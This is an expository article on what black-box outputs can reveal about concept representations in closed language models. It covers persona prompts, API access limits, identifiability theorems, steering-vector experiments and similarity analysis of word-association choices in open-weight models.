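# What behaviour alone can reveal about concept representations in closed language models

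## Closed models, concept representations and persona prompts

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next small piece of text is. Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine these probabilities. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run such an open-weight model, record what happens inside it and alter it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private. Outsiders can do little more with these closed models than send text and read the reply, sometimes with a few probabilities attached.

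Many questions about closed models are still about their internal workings. A hospital that plans to give a model the instruction "You are an experienced physician" might want to know whether this changes the model's understanding of risk or only gives it a doctor's vocabulary. Psychologists have a similar problem with people, whose thoughts they infer from answers and reaction times. With language models, researchers can partly check such inferences by using open-weight models of the same general design to compare answers with the internal workings that produced them.

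### From a sentence to a probability

Given the unfinished sentence "Surgery always carries some", a language model first splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Here the tokens might be "Surgery", "always", "carries" and "some". A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

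These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer updates every token's vector using information from the tokens before it. At the bottom of the stack, the vector for "some" is the same in every sentence. A few layers up, it includes information from "Surgery" and "carries", which makes it specific to this sentence. The vector for a token at a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) write the hidden state at layer ℓ for the last token of the prompt x as h_ℓ(x). The last token matters most here because the model computes the next word from its vector.

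That final step belongs to the output layer. It converts the top hidden state for "some" into one score, a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(oᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ)

where oᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only three continuations were in play, with logits of 5 for "risk", 3 for "danger" and 2 for "pain". Their probabilities come out at about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Interfaces usually report the natural logarithms of such numbers, the log probabilities, here −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17. The gap between two log probabilities equals the gap between the two logits, so an outsider who receives them learns something exact about the model's scores. An outsider who sees only the text learns that "risk" came up this time.

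The model then draws a token, adds it to the sentence and repeats the computation. Two common settings affect the draw. Temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities, and top_p excludes the least likely tokens.

Most of the strongest current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The visible reply then continues from hundreds or thousands of tokens that the user may never see. A persona can therefore affect an answer through this reasoning as well as directly.

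### Three senses of "represent"

Researchers use "concept representation" to mean a pattern in a model's hidden states that carries information about a concept. Some also mean that the model uses this pattern to produce its output. Researchers who use the term may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that someone can decode the information. A researcher collects hidden states from sentences about dangerous and safe activities and trains a probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also works on new sentences, the hidden states carry information that distinguishes the groups, but that information may be about something other than danger, such as sentence length. Venkatesh and Kurapath point to earlier work in which a linear direction succeeded for reasons unrelated to the information it was supposed to capture.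 A probe's success also doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

In another sense, a concept's representation is its position among other concepts. The researcher takes one vector for "risk", one for "danger", one for "insurance" and so on, and computes the similarity of every pair, often as the cosine of the angle between them. The resulting table describes the representational geometry. It shows, for example, whether "risk" is closer to "danger" or to "probability". The table doesn't preserve the individual numbers in the vectors, and rotating all the vectors together leaves it unchanged. Researchers can therefore compare the geometries of two models whose vectors have nothing else in common.

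The strongest claim is causal: this state makes the model say what it says. To test it, a researcher has to intervene. In the procedure that Venkatesh and Kurapath describe, one averages the hidden states for prompts that express a trait, subtracts the average for contrasting prompts, and adds the resulting steering vector v while the model runs:

h̃ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. They did this for five traits, among them formality and truthfulness, with 50 pairs of prompts for each trait, at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. A shift in the output shows that the added vector has an effect. To say that the vector represents honesty, they argue, presupposes that it is the one direction doing the causal work, and behaviour alone cannot establish that because many different vectors produce nearly the same output.

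A concept can be represented in one sense but not in another. A hidden state may carry information that no later computation uses, and two concepts may sit close together in the geometry while only one of them affects a given answer. The claim "the persona changes how the model represents risk" is therefore incomplete unless the writer says which sense of "represents" they mean.

### Levels of access

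How much an investigator can do depends on what the provider exposes. The table lists the levels of access from least to most, using the surgery sentence and its invented probabilities.

| Access | What the investigator gets | With "Surgery always carries some" |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The words the model writes | "risk", on most tries |
| Text with some probabilities | Log probabilities for the few likeliest tokens at each position | "risk" 0.84, "danger" 0.11 |
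| Fine-tuning through an interface | A private copy that the provider trains further on the investigator's examples, still visible only through its outputs | How the continuation shifts after training on, say, surgical notes |
| Hidden states | The vectors at one or more layers, sometimes with the means to change them | The vector for "some" at layer 16 |
| Full weights | The whole model, to run, edit and retrain | Every vector at every layer, and the output after any edit |

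The upper three levels are forms of black-box access, and the lower two are white-box. Fine-tuning differs from the other levels because it lets an investigator change the inside of a model without seeing it. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), an open specification meant for use across providers, includes a setting called top_logprobs. This setting lets a user choose how many of the most likely candidates for each token the reply should list, each with its log probability. A provider may support the setting or refuse it.

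The strongest models now mostly do not provide log probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* for September 3, 2026 lists GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, as supporting neither log probabilities nor custom values of temperature and top_p. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requires requests to omit all of these settings unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack that option, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it. This implies that those three still return log probabilities when they answer without reasoning first, though OpenAI does not state this outright. A researcher who uses one of them is studying a different model from the flagship, in a mode that many users will never run.

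Even models that provide log probabilities may not return them in every configuration. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer described getting log probabilities from both models with reasoning off, but an empty list when the request also forced the answer into a fixed format. This is a problem for anyone who wants the model to pick from a list and also wants to know how close the choice was. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quoted an error message stating that log probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models. Reports for Google's models are older. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user received an error after asking for probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is several generations behind Google's current models. Sending a trial request is a faster way to check whether a model returns log probabilities than reading the forums.

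Anthropic's models are more closed in this respect. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its page on using OpenAI's software with Claude, lists the log probabilities field as always empty. Users could once write the beginning of Claude's answer, which was useful to investigators. They could open the reply with "On a scale from 0 to 10, the risk is" and leave Claude to continue. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended the technique for controlling the format of an answer and for keeping Claude in character during role-play. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 now return an error when a user tries it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, and Claude Sonnet 5 rejects any non-default temperature or top_p.

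Developers also cannot see the raw reasoning of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, only a summary of it. Anthropic's interface returns the reasoning itself as encrypted blocks and checks that each block comes back with the same instructions and messages that produced it. This prevents an otherwise attractive experiment, in which an investigator would take the reasoning that Claude produced as a physician, place it in a conversation without the persona, and see whether the answer follows the reasoning or the instruction.

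OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning. It closed its self-serve service to new customers on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, existing customers will no longer be able to start new fine-tuning jobs, although existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Model retirements also hinder research on closed models. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, after which outsiders will have no ordinary way to repeat a study of either.

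So an investigator should plan to have only text from the strongest models, though some smaller or older models also provide probabilities.

### What a persona prompt might change

A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a given character, profession or kind of person. It usually sits in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, distinguish this instruction from the persona, which they define as a consistent set of tendencies across responses. In their notation, a model with weights θ gives reply y to question x under system prompt c with probability π_θ(y | x, c). In one of their examples, c is an instruction to agree unconditionally with the user, and x is the question of whether remote work is always better than working on site.

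Persona prompts can have large effects on behaviour. When Li and colleagues instructed Llama-3.1-8B to be impolite, another language model rated how strongly its replies expressed the trait, and they averaged about 3.8 on a scale of 0 to 4. The trait also did not depend on a particular set of answers. After one method of retraining, the model could recover about four fifths less of its earlier impolite replies, by one measure, but its new replies were almost as rude. Li and colleagues add that a persona can alter judgement, confidence and recommendations as well as tone.

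In π_θ(y | x, c), the persona prompt changes c but not θ. It puts extra tokens before the question, and because every layer draws on earlier tokens, this almost always changes the hidden states for the question. A remark about the weather in the system prompt would do the same. A difference in hidden states is therefore not enough to count as a change in what the model represents. The difference could be one of three main kinds.

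On the wording reading, the persona changes only the model's vocabulary and manner. For example, a model given a physician persona writes "adverse event" where the default assistant writes "something going wrong", but both give the same estimate of how often it happens.

On the role-play reading, the content of the answers also changes, but the model is answering as a character and its own representation of the facts does not change. For example, a model told to play a surgeon in 1840 who sees no need to wash his hands may argue fluently for that view while its hidden states still carry the information that he is wrong.

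On the representation reading, the persona changes how the model represents the concept itself. Depending on the sense of "represent", this could mean that a probe would decode something different about the same facts, that the position of "risk" relative to related concepts changes, or that a different internal state now causes the answers.

The same interpretation need not hold for every concept. A persona prompt might change a model's representation of a loose concept such as "risk" but not its representation of the boiling point of water. Deciding between the interpretations requires evidence from inside models, which is available only for open-weight ones.

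### The physician study

A hypothetical study shows how easily the different interpretations can be confused. Its investigators have text-only access to a closed model and want to know whether a physician persona changes how the model represents "risk". They run every question twice, once under "You are a helpful assistant" and once under "You are an experienced physician". Each question asks which two of the same seven words (danger, harm, uncertainty, probability, complication, gamble, insurance) are closest in meaning to "risk". The model mostly picks "danger" and "uncertainty" as an assistant, and "complication" and "probability" as a physician. The investigators conclude in their draft title that the persona changes the model's representation of risk.

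The model's answers changed with the persona, and there are three possible explanations. "Complication" may be the physician's word for what the assistant calls "danger". If so, the difference should shrink when the investigators remove clinical words from the list. The model may instead be giving the answer it expects of a physician, in which case it should return to "danger" and "uncertainty" on questions outside that role. Or "risk" may have moved towards "complication" in the hidden states, and the shift should then also appear in tasks that don't ask for a doctor's opinion. The investigators cannot inspect the hidden states, and the paper's title claims more than their two sets of word choices show.

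## What outputs can and cannot determine about representations

In the 1970s, psychologists faced the same problem as the physician study. When people judge whether a tilted letter R is normal or mirror-reversed, they take longer the further the letter is from upright, and many report turning a picture of it in their heads. Some researchers, including Allan Paivio and Stephen Kosslyn, thought the mind stores visual information in a picture-like form. Others thought it stores abstract propositions, such as which line meets which and at what angle. John Anderson, who had defended the propositional view, came to think that behaviour alone could not settle the question.

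### Anderson's mimicry argument

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, started from the point that a representation predicts nothing until someone adds the processes that use it. In his scheme, an encoding process E turns a stimulus S into an internal representation, a process T transforms one representation into another, and a decoding process D turns the last one into a response. Now take a rival theory with quite different representations, and let φ be a one-to-one translation from the original theory's representations into the rival's. The rival can copy every step if its own processes are

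E\*(S) = φ(E(S)),  T\* = φ ∘ T ∘ φ⁻¹,  D\* = D ∘ φ⁻¹

Read from right to left, T\* translates a representation back into the original format, applies the original transformation and translates the result into the rival theory's format. Every state in the rival theory is then a translation of a state in the original, and the two theories predict the same response to every stimulus.

In the letter task, under an imagery theory, the mind might store the R as a grid of filled and empty squares, rotate the grid in small steps until it is upright, and compare it with a stored R. Under a propositional theory, the mind might instead store a list of line segments, each with its angle to an axis, change the angles a little at each step, and compare the lists at the end. Both theories predict longer response times for more tilted letters.

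The translation has to preserve every distinction in the original theory. A theory that encodes "danger" and "harm" identically cannot mimic one that encodes them differently, because no later process can recover the difference. Behaviour can therefore establish a minimum set of distinctions that a model must encode. If a model reliably gives different answers when only one word of the question changes, its hidden states must encode that difference somewhere, though the answers don't show how.

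Anderson's critics thought he had proved less than he claimed. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, rejected the assumption that an invertible translation connects the states of rival theories, and argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, argued that matching behaviour gives only "weak equivalence", and that psychologists rightly ask for more. For example, they would prefer a theory in which response times follow from the number of operations performed to one that calculates the same times from an equation. Pylyshyn also pointed out that a claim about mental processes can be true or false before anyone knows how to test it, and the same is true of a claim about the hidden states of a closed model.

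Response times are less useful with language models than with people. Every token passes through the same number of layers, so the time per token depends mostly on the hardware and on how busy the provider's servers are. The length of a model's written reasoning is a closer counterpart to a person's thinking time, but many internal processes could produce reasoning of the same length.

Anderson thought that simplicity and efficiency might show whether people use one format or two, but not which formats they use. To identify the formats, he wanted decisive physiological data, which he doubted neuroscience would supply. Researchers with an open-weight model have the equivalent of such data, but those studying a closed model from outside still lack it, as Anderson did.

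### Equal outputs and linear maps

For language models there is a more exact version of the question, with a partly encouraging answer. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider all models of the form

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where x is the text so far and y is a possible next token. The embedding f(x) is the hidden state at the top of the stack. The unembedding g(y) is a fixed vector for token y in the output layer. Both have M numbers, and their dot product is the token's logit. GPT-2 and GPT-3 belong to this class, as do many image classifiers.

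In a toy model with M = 2, the embedding after "Surgery always carries some" is (2, 1) and the unembedding of "risk" is (1, 3), so the logit is 2×1 + 1×3 = 5. Suppose we double the first number of every embedding and halve the second, then halve the first number of every unembedding and double the second. The embedding becomes (4, 0.5), the unembedding becomes (0.5, 6), and the logit is still 4×0.5 + 0.5×6 = 5. The logits stay the same for every context and token, so no output changes.

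The stretch does change the geometry. Suppose that a sentence about driving at night has the embedding (1, 2). Its cosine with the surgery sentence is 0.80 before the stretch and 0.94 after it. For a sentence about lottery tickets, at (2, −1), the cosine rises from 0.60 to 0.97. The surgery sentence is therefore closer to the driving sentence before the stretch and closer to the lottery sentence after it. Someone who had every output of both models could not tell which of the two arrangements either model used.

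If a model meets a diversity condition, the representations of any model with the same outputs can differ from its own only by linear maps of this sort. Given a reference input x₀ and a reference token y₀, the model is diverse if some M of the embedding differences f(x) − f(x₀) are linearly independent, and some M of the unembedding differences g(y) − g(y₀) are too. This means that each set of differences spans all M dimensions rather than lying in a flat slice of the space. Nielsen and colleagues expect models like GPT-2 to meet the condition easily, because they have about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. Having more tokens than dimensions makes diversity possible but doesn't guarantee it.

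The linear identifiability theorem then runs as follows. If two models of this class give the same probability to every token after every input, and one of them is diverse, there is a single invertible matrix A such that f(x) = A f′(x) for every x, where the prime marks the other model. The proof starts from the gap between two log probabilities:

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

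The left side contains only outputs. Let L be a matrix whose columns are the shifted unembeddings of M tokens, chosen so that these vectors are linearly independent. The M gaps are then the entries of Lᵀf(x). The other model has the same outputs, so Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). Solving for f(x) gives f(x) = Af′(x), where A = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ. Since A does not depend on x, the same map works for every input.

The theorem has different consequences for different senses of "represent". A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, and after a linear map a probe with adjusted weights computes the same sum. Complete outputs therefore determine what a linear probe could decode from the final layer, but not cosines or the geometry built on them. Researchers can instead compare models using measures that ignore linear maps, such as those based on canonical correlation, which finds the best-matching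 directions in two sets of vectors. Nielsen and colleagues note that Kornblith and colleagues argue for ignoring only rotations and reflections, since the relative sizes of activations may matter to the task. Which measure is right is an open question.

### Limits of the theorem

The most serious limit is that the theorem covers only the final-layer embedding and the unembeddings. Two networks can compute the same f(x) through entirely different intermediate layers, and Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of those layers as an open problem. Venkatesh and Kurapath give an example in which they multiply the hidden states at one layer by an invertible matrix B and the next layer's weights by B⁻¹, which cancels the change and leaves every output the same. This is Anderson's translation in matrix form. Their example uses a plain layer. The extra connections and rescaling steps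 in a real transformer restrict which matrices will work, but equal outputs still don't determine the intermediate representations.

The theorem also requires exact equality for every token and every input, which is far more than an outsider can check in a closed model.

A persona comparison is simpler in one respect, because both conditions use the same weights and so the same unembeddings. If the physician prompt and the assistant prompt gave every token the same probability at some position, the two final hidden states would have to be identical, with no stretching needed to match them, as long as the unembeddings are diverse. Usually the probabilities differ, and then the final states differ too. But the model picks its next word from the final state, so a persona that changed only vocabulary would change this state just as surely as one that changed the concept. Comparing final states,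 which outputs can determine, is therefore a poor way to tell the two apart.

### Models that nearly agree

Real models never agree exactly, so the theorem is useful in practice only if nearly equal outputs imply nearly equivalent embeddings. The usual measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p‖p′) = Σ_y p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)]

averaged over inputs. Nielsen and colleagues prove that it can be as small as one likes while the embeddings remain far from any linear match.

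The KL divergence weights each token by its probability, so unlikely tokens have little effect on it. Suppose two models both give "risk" a probability of 0.998 after the surgery sentence. The first gives "danger" 0.0019 and "banana" 0.0001, and the second swaps these two probabilities. The divergence is only about 0.005, and a hundred continuations sampled from each model would probably all be "risk". Yet the log probability of "danger" is 2.9 higher than that of "banana" in the first model and 2.9 lower in the second. The embeddings have to produce these gaps, so rare tokens carry much of the information about where the embeddings lie.

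The proof builds on this by representing the unembeddings as arrows of length ρ pointing outwards from the centre of a circle, one for each token. The embeddings of the contexts that favour a token cluster near its arrow. A second model assigns the arrows to the tokens in a different order and moves each cluster with its token, so "risk" might move from between "danger" and "gamble" to between "insurance" and "probability". Each context embedding keeps its length and its angle to its own token's arrow, so the context's most likely token stays the same. As the arrows get longer, both models become almost certain of that token and the KL divergence between them falls towards zero. The embeddings stay fixed as the arrows lengthen, and for a suitable reordering no linear map turns one model's arrangement into the other's.

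Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair of models. In the table, a mean canonical correlation of 1 would be a perfect linear match.

| Arrow length ρ | KL divergence | Log-likelihood variance distance | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 1.3176 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 1.3171 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 1.3172 | 0.0010 |

The third column shows a distance they designed to catch such cases. For each token, it scales the log probabilities in each model by how much that token's lead over a reference token varies across inputs, then measures how much the difference between the two models' scaled values varies. It repeats this with inputs and tokens swapped. Apart from two lightly weighted terms, the distance is the largest of these results. Unlikely tokens count as much as likely ones. Under some technical conditions, if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity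 of the representations (0 for a perfect match) is at most 2Mε.

An outsider can't make much use of this guarantee. It is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), or about 0.00012 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B. It also requires the log probabilities of every token but one, and interfaces that return only the most likely tokens omit the unlikely ones, to which the KL divergence already gives little weight. The bound is probably too pessimistic, though, because in the experiments similar representations went with smaller distances well before the bound became informative.

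The shuffled clock example does not establish how often trained models behave the same way. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, using two-dimensional embeddings so that they could plot them. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one training run, and between the cars and the horses in another. The two models had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55.

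These classifiers show that equally good models can arrange their concepts differently, but not that nearly identical models do, because the KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.13, higher than for any pair in the table. Having only two dimensions also forces the categories into a ring where each has just two neighbours, whereas a language model with thousands of dimensions can put trucks near cars, ships and horses at once.

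In another experiment, Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to sort points on a plane into slices by angle. They used 20 random initialisations at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept the networks with over 90% accuracy. Wider networks had distributions that were closer to one another under the new distance, and their representations were more similar. This is encouraging for large models, though the task is much simpler than language.

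### Many steering vectors, one effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath's steering experiments give the investigator more power, since they intervene directly in the middle layers. With a steering vector v and a small strength α, the logits o are approximately

o(x, v) ≈ o(x, 0) + α J(x) v

where J(x), the Jacobian, has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the hidden state. Each entry is the rate at which a logit changes with one of those numbers. If some direction v₀ satisfies J(x)v₀ = 0, it lies in the null space of J(x), and adding it to v leaves every logit where it was, to this approximation. Suppose that hidden states had three numbers and the later layers ignored the last one. Steering with (1, 2, 0) and with (1, 2, 7) would then have the same effect, and nobody could work out from the output which vector was "the" politeness direction.

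To test this, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random vectors at right angles to v and scored the replies with automatic classifiers for each trait. They report the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. With 50 vectors per trait, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, and three of the ten combinations of trait and model exceeded 0.2. Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared v with a vector from a different method, the direction along which the hidden states vary most. The two vectors pointed in different directions, with cosines from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the absolute value of d never exceeded about 0.25.

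Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that steering vectors are non-identifiable, and that no amount of behavioural data would help. Their proof needs a direction that has no effect on the output for any prompt, so the direction must lie in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian. They state this requirement but assume without proof that such a direction exists. The Jacobian changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction in one null space may not be in another. It also has far more rows than columns, so it need not have a null space.

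Their estimate of its size doesn't fill the gap, because they didn't compute the Jacobian. They recorded hidden states for 200 prompts and counted the directions in which the states hardly varied. But a direction that hidden states rarely take may still have a strong effect when someone pushes them along it, which is exactly what steering does. The count is also nearly a foregone conclusion. With one hidden state per prompt, 200 states can vary in at most 199 directions, so the method would classify at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions as null whatever the model was like. (Venkatesh and Kurapath report about 94%, but the ranks they list imply nearly 99%.)

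Their own logit measurements are evidence against this. Adding a vector in a null direction should not change the logits. But adding a vector perpendicular to v and of the same length moved the logits 85% to 105% as far as v had in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing v with a random vector moved the logits even further. This is expected, because the replacement removes v as well as adding a new vector. If all directions affected the logits equally, the ratio of the two shifts would be about 1/√2, or 0.71, and the ratios for Qwen are between 0.67 and 0.73. So the added vectors did change the output, in ways that the trait classifiers mostly did not detect.

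The size of v's own effect also matters. Suppose that steering with v raised the politeness score by a d of only 0.1. Removing v altogether would then count as a negligible change, so finding that v plus a random vector scores about the same as v would mean very little. The same finding would mean much more if v raised the score by a d of 2. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that steering reliably shifted behaviour, and they plot scores from no steering upwards, but the effect sizes they report all compare one steered condition with another.

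One result suggests that the effect may sometimes have been small. For sentiment in Llama, the two extraction methods gave vectors with a cosine of −0.54, yet the scores differed by a d of only 0.19. The sign of a direction of greatest variation is arbitrary, so the opposite vector would have been an equally valid choice. If either vector had strongly raised the sentiment score, its opposite should have lowered it. Similar scores from two vectors that point partly against each other are easier to explain if neither vector changed the score much. In another test, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on familiar prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but extra noise would normally lower d by increasing the standard deviation in its denominator.

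Even without a null space, many steering vectors will produce the same average politeness score over a fixed set of prompts, though their full outputs may differ. The score is a single number, so to first order only one direction in the hidden state changes it, and Llama's other 4,095 independent directions have no effect. Similarly, when a persona prompt makes a closed model ruder, many different changes in its hidden states could produce the same change in its rudeness score. Richer measurements, such as probabilities for many tokens on many prompts, would rule out some of these possibilities.

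### Trained models are a special case

These arguments show that two systems with the same or similar outputs could differ inside. Investigators want to know how trained systems actually differ, which is an empirical question. Nobody designed the shuffled clock to predict text, and gradient descent may never produce anything like it in a large language model.

There are some reasons for optimism. Roeder and colleagues, cited by Nielsen and colleagues, observed that learned representations tend towards linear equivalence as models and datasets grow. Nielsen and colleagues also note that representations often seem robust to changes in architecture, training data and optimiser, and that nobody has fully explained why. Even in their two-dimensional classifiers, the representations of trucks ended up next to those of cars across repeated runs.

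Natural language probably constrains representations more than the clock construction does, because that construction relies on models that are almost certain of every answer. Many sentences have several plausible continuations, and a model that predicts them well has to get the relative probabilities of words such as "risk", "danger" and "pain" roughly right, which constrains its embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues point out that often only a few next tokens are plausible, so each context supplies only a few such constraints, but a model is trained on a vast number of contexts.

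Anderson made a similar argument from efficiency. His construction guarantees that a rival theory can match any behaviour, but the rival may have to translate back and forth between representations at every step. A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of these extra steps, and there is no obvious reason for training to produce them. Some internal arrangements are therefore more likely than others, though none is ruled out.

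An investigator can use a regularity of this kind to infer representations from outputs, as a doctor infers a disease from symptoms. The inference is only as reliable as the evidence for the regularity. Researchers can gather that evidence from open-weight models by measuring how well word choices agree with hidden states and how similar one model's representations are to another's. For the physician study, they would have to take these measurements with the persona prompt in place, because a link between answers and hidden states that holds for the default assistant could fail when the model adopts a persona.

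## Recovering the similarity structure of concepts from choices

In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) measured how well word choices agree with hidden states. They asked eight open-weight models millions of questions about which words go together, used the answers to estimate how similar any two words are for each model, and compared these estimates with the similarities between the same model's hidden states.

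Their study examines the geometry of representations, such as whether "risk" lies closer to "danger" or to "insurance". Nielsen and colleagues' stretched embeddings show that a model's outputs do not mathematically determine the cosines between its hidden states, so any agreement between the two is an empirical regularity of trained models.

### From choices to similarities

The investigator starts by choosing a vocabulary. Schiekiera and colleagues used the 5,000 most frequent English nouns for which they could find 50 example sentences in a large collection of web text. A study of "risk" would need unrelated words as well as near-synonyms such as "danger", because the distance from "risk" to "banana" is also part of the similarity structure.

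Each word then serves as the cue in turn. In the forced-choice task, the model sees the cue and 16 candidate words, and picks the two most similar or closely related to the cue. For "dog", a list might contain "banana", "violin", "cat", "leash" and a dozen others. The investigators randomly divide the remaining 4,999 words into 313 lists, so that every word appears with the cue exactly once. In the free-association task, the model sees only the cue and names five words that come to mind. Each model does this 126 times per cue, with random sampling. The two tasks give almost the same number of responses per cue, 626 and 630.

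The responses go into a table of counts, with a row for each cue and a column for each response word. Here is an invented table with ten responses per cue:

| Cue | "animal" | "noise" | "road" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| wolf | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| truck | 0 | 1 | 9 |

The similarity of two cues is the cosine between their rows, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths:

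cos(dog, wolf) = (8×6 + 2×3 + 0×1) / (√68 × √46) ≈ 0.97

The same formula gives 0.03 for "dog" and "truck" and 0.20 for "wolf" and "truck". "Dog" and "wolf" come out as similar because they attract the same responses, even though neither was a response to the other.

Some response words are popular with almost every cue, and two cues that share only a popular word can look more alike than they should. To correct for this, Schiekiera and colleagues replaced each count with its positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI):

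PPMI(i, j) = max(0, log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))])

P(i, j) is the share of all responses that fall in the cell for cue i and response j, P(i) is the share in row i, and P(j) is the share in column j. The ratio compares how often response j followed cue i with how often it would if cues and responses were unrelated.

In the invented table, 8 of the 30 responses pair "dog" with "animal". The "dog" row totals 10 and the "animal" column totals 14, so the ratio is (8/30) / (10/30 × 14/30) = 1.71, and its natural logarithm is 0.54. "Noise" is given in response to "dog" as often as to the average cue, so the ratio is 1 and the PPMI is 0. "Road" is given in response to "wolf" less often than average, so the logarithm is negative and PPMI replaces it with 0. The new rows are (0.54, 0, 0) for "dog", (0.25, 0.41, 0) for "wolf" and (0, 0, 0.99) for "truck". The cosine between "dog" and "wolf" falls to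 0.53, and "truck" has a cosine of 0 with both.

The correction is this drastic only because the table is tiny. In the real data, it made little difference to the forced-choice results but improved the free-association ones.

### Comparing two tables

The investigator also needs a table of the cosines between the model's hidden states for the same words. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) then correlates the similarities in the two tables across word pairs.

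Suppose that the hidden-state cosines are 0.60 for dog–wolf, 0.20 for dog–truck and 0.10 for wolf–truck. The corresponding cosines from the raw counts were 0.97, 0.03 and 0.20. The Pearson correlation between the two lists is 0.94. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the values, is 0.5, because the two lists rank the truck pairs in opposite orders. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014), a guide for neuroscientists, recommends rank correlations because there is rarely a reason to expect a linear relationship between two sets of similarities. Schiekiera and colleagues used Pearson correlations.

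Ordinary significance tests don't work here, because the pairs are not independent. Two hundred words make 19,900 pairs, and an error in one word's vector affects 199 of them. Nili and colleagues describe a test that shuffles the word labels of one table many times and counts how often the shuffled table correlates with the other table as strongly as the original does. Six words have only 720 orderings, which is too few for this test, and their software requires at least 20 items.

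They also advise estimating a noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect theory would reach given the noise in the data. Brain researchers do this by comparing each person with the average of the others. With a language model, an investigator could repeat the whole forced-choice task with newly shuffled lists and correlate the two resulting tables. If they correlated at 0.6, the highest correlation to expect with the hidden states would be about √0.6, or 0.77, and a lower result would have to be judged against 0.77 instead of 1.

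### Results for eight open-weight models

The eight models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters and include Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Microsoft's phi-4. Together they completed over 17.5 million trials, about 12.5 million of them forced choices. Models often broke the rules of the forced-choice task, for instance by picking a word that was not on the list. On the first attempt, 85% of answers were valid (62% for the worst model), and a corrective prompt with up to five retries raised the overall share to 96%.

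Because a word's hidden state depends on the text before it, Schiekiera and colleagues extracted the vectors in four ways. One averaged the word's hidden states over its 50 example sentences. Another put the word into the question "What is the meaning of the word …?" The other two used the instructions for the forced-choice and free-association tasks, without the candidate list. In each case they subtracted the vocabulary's average vector before taking cosines, because hidden states in a layer tend to point in roughly the same direction, which can hide differences between words.

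They compared the hidden-state geometry with the two behavioural geometries and with three others obtained without questioning the model. The first comes from FastText, a set of word vectors trained on web text, with one fixed vector per word. The second comes from BERT, an older and much smaller language model. The third is the cross-model consensus, which for a given model is the average of the hidden-state similarities in the other seven models, over all their layers.

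The table gives the correlations with a model's own hidden-state geometry, averaged over models, layers and extraction methods.

| Source of the similarities | Mean correlation (r) | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-model consensus | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| FastText | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Free association | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.01 |

A correlation of 0.43 means that forced choices account for about 18% (0.43 squared) of the variance in hidden-state similarity. Suppose the choices imply that "risk" is closer to "danger" than "truck" is to "wolf". If the similarities were roughly normally distributed, the same ordering would hold in the hidden states about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss and 77% for the consensus.

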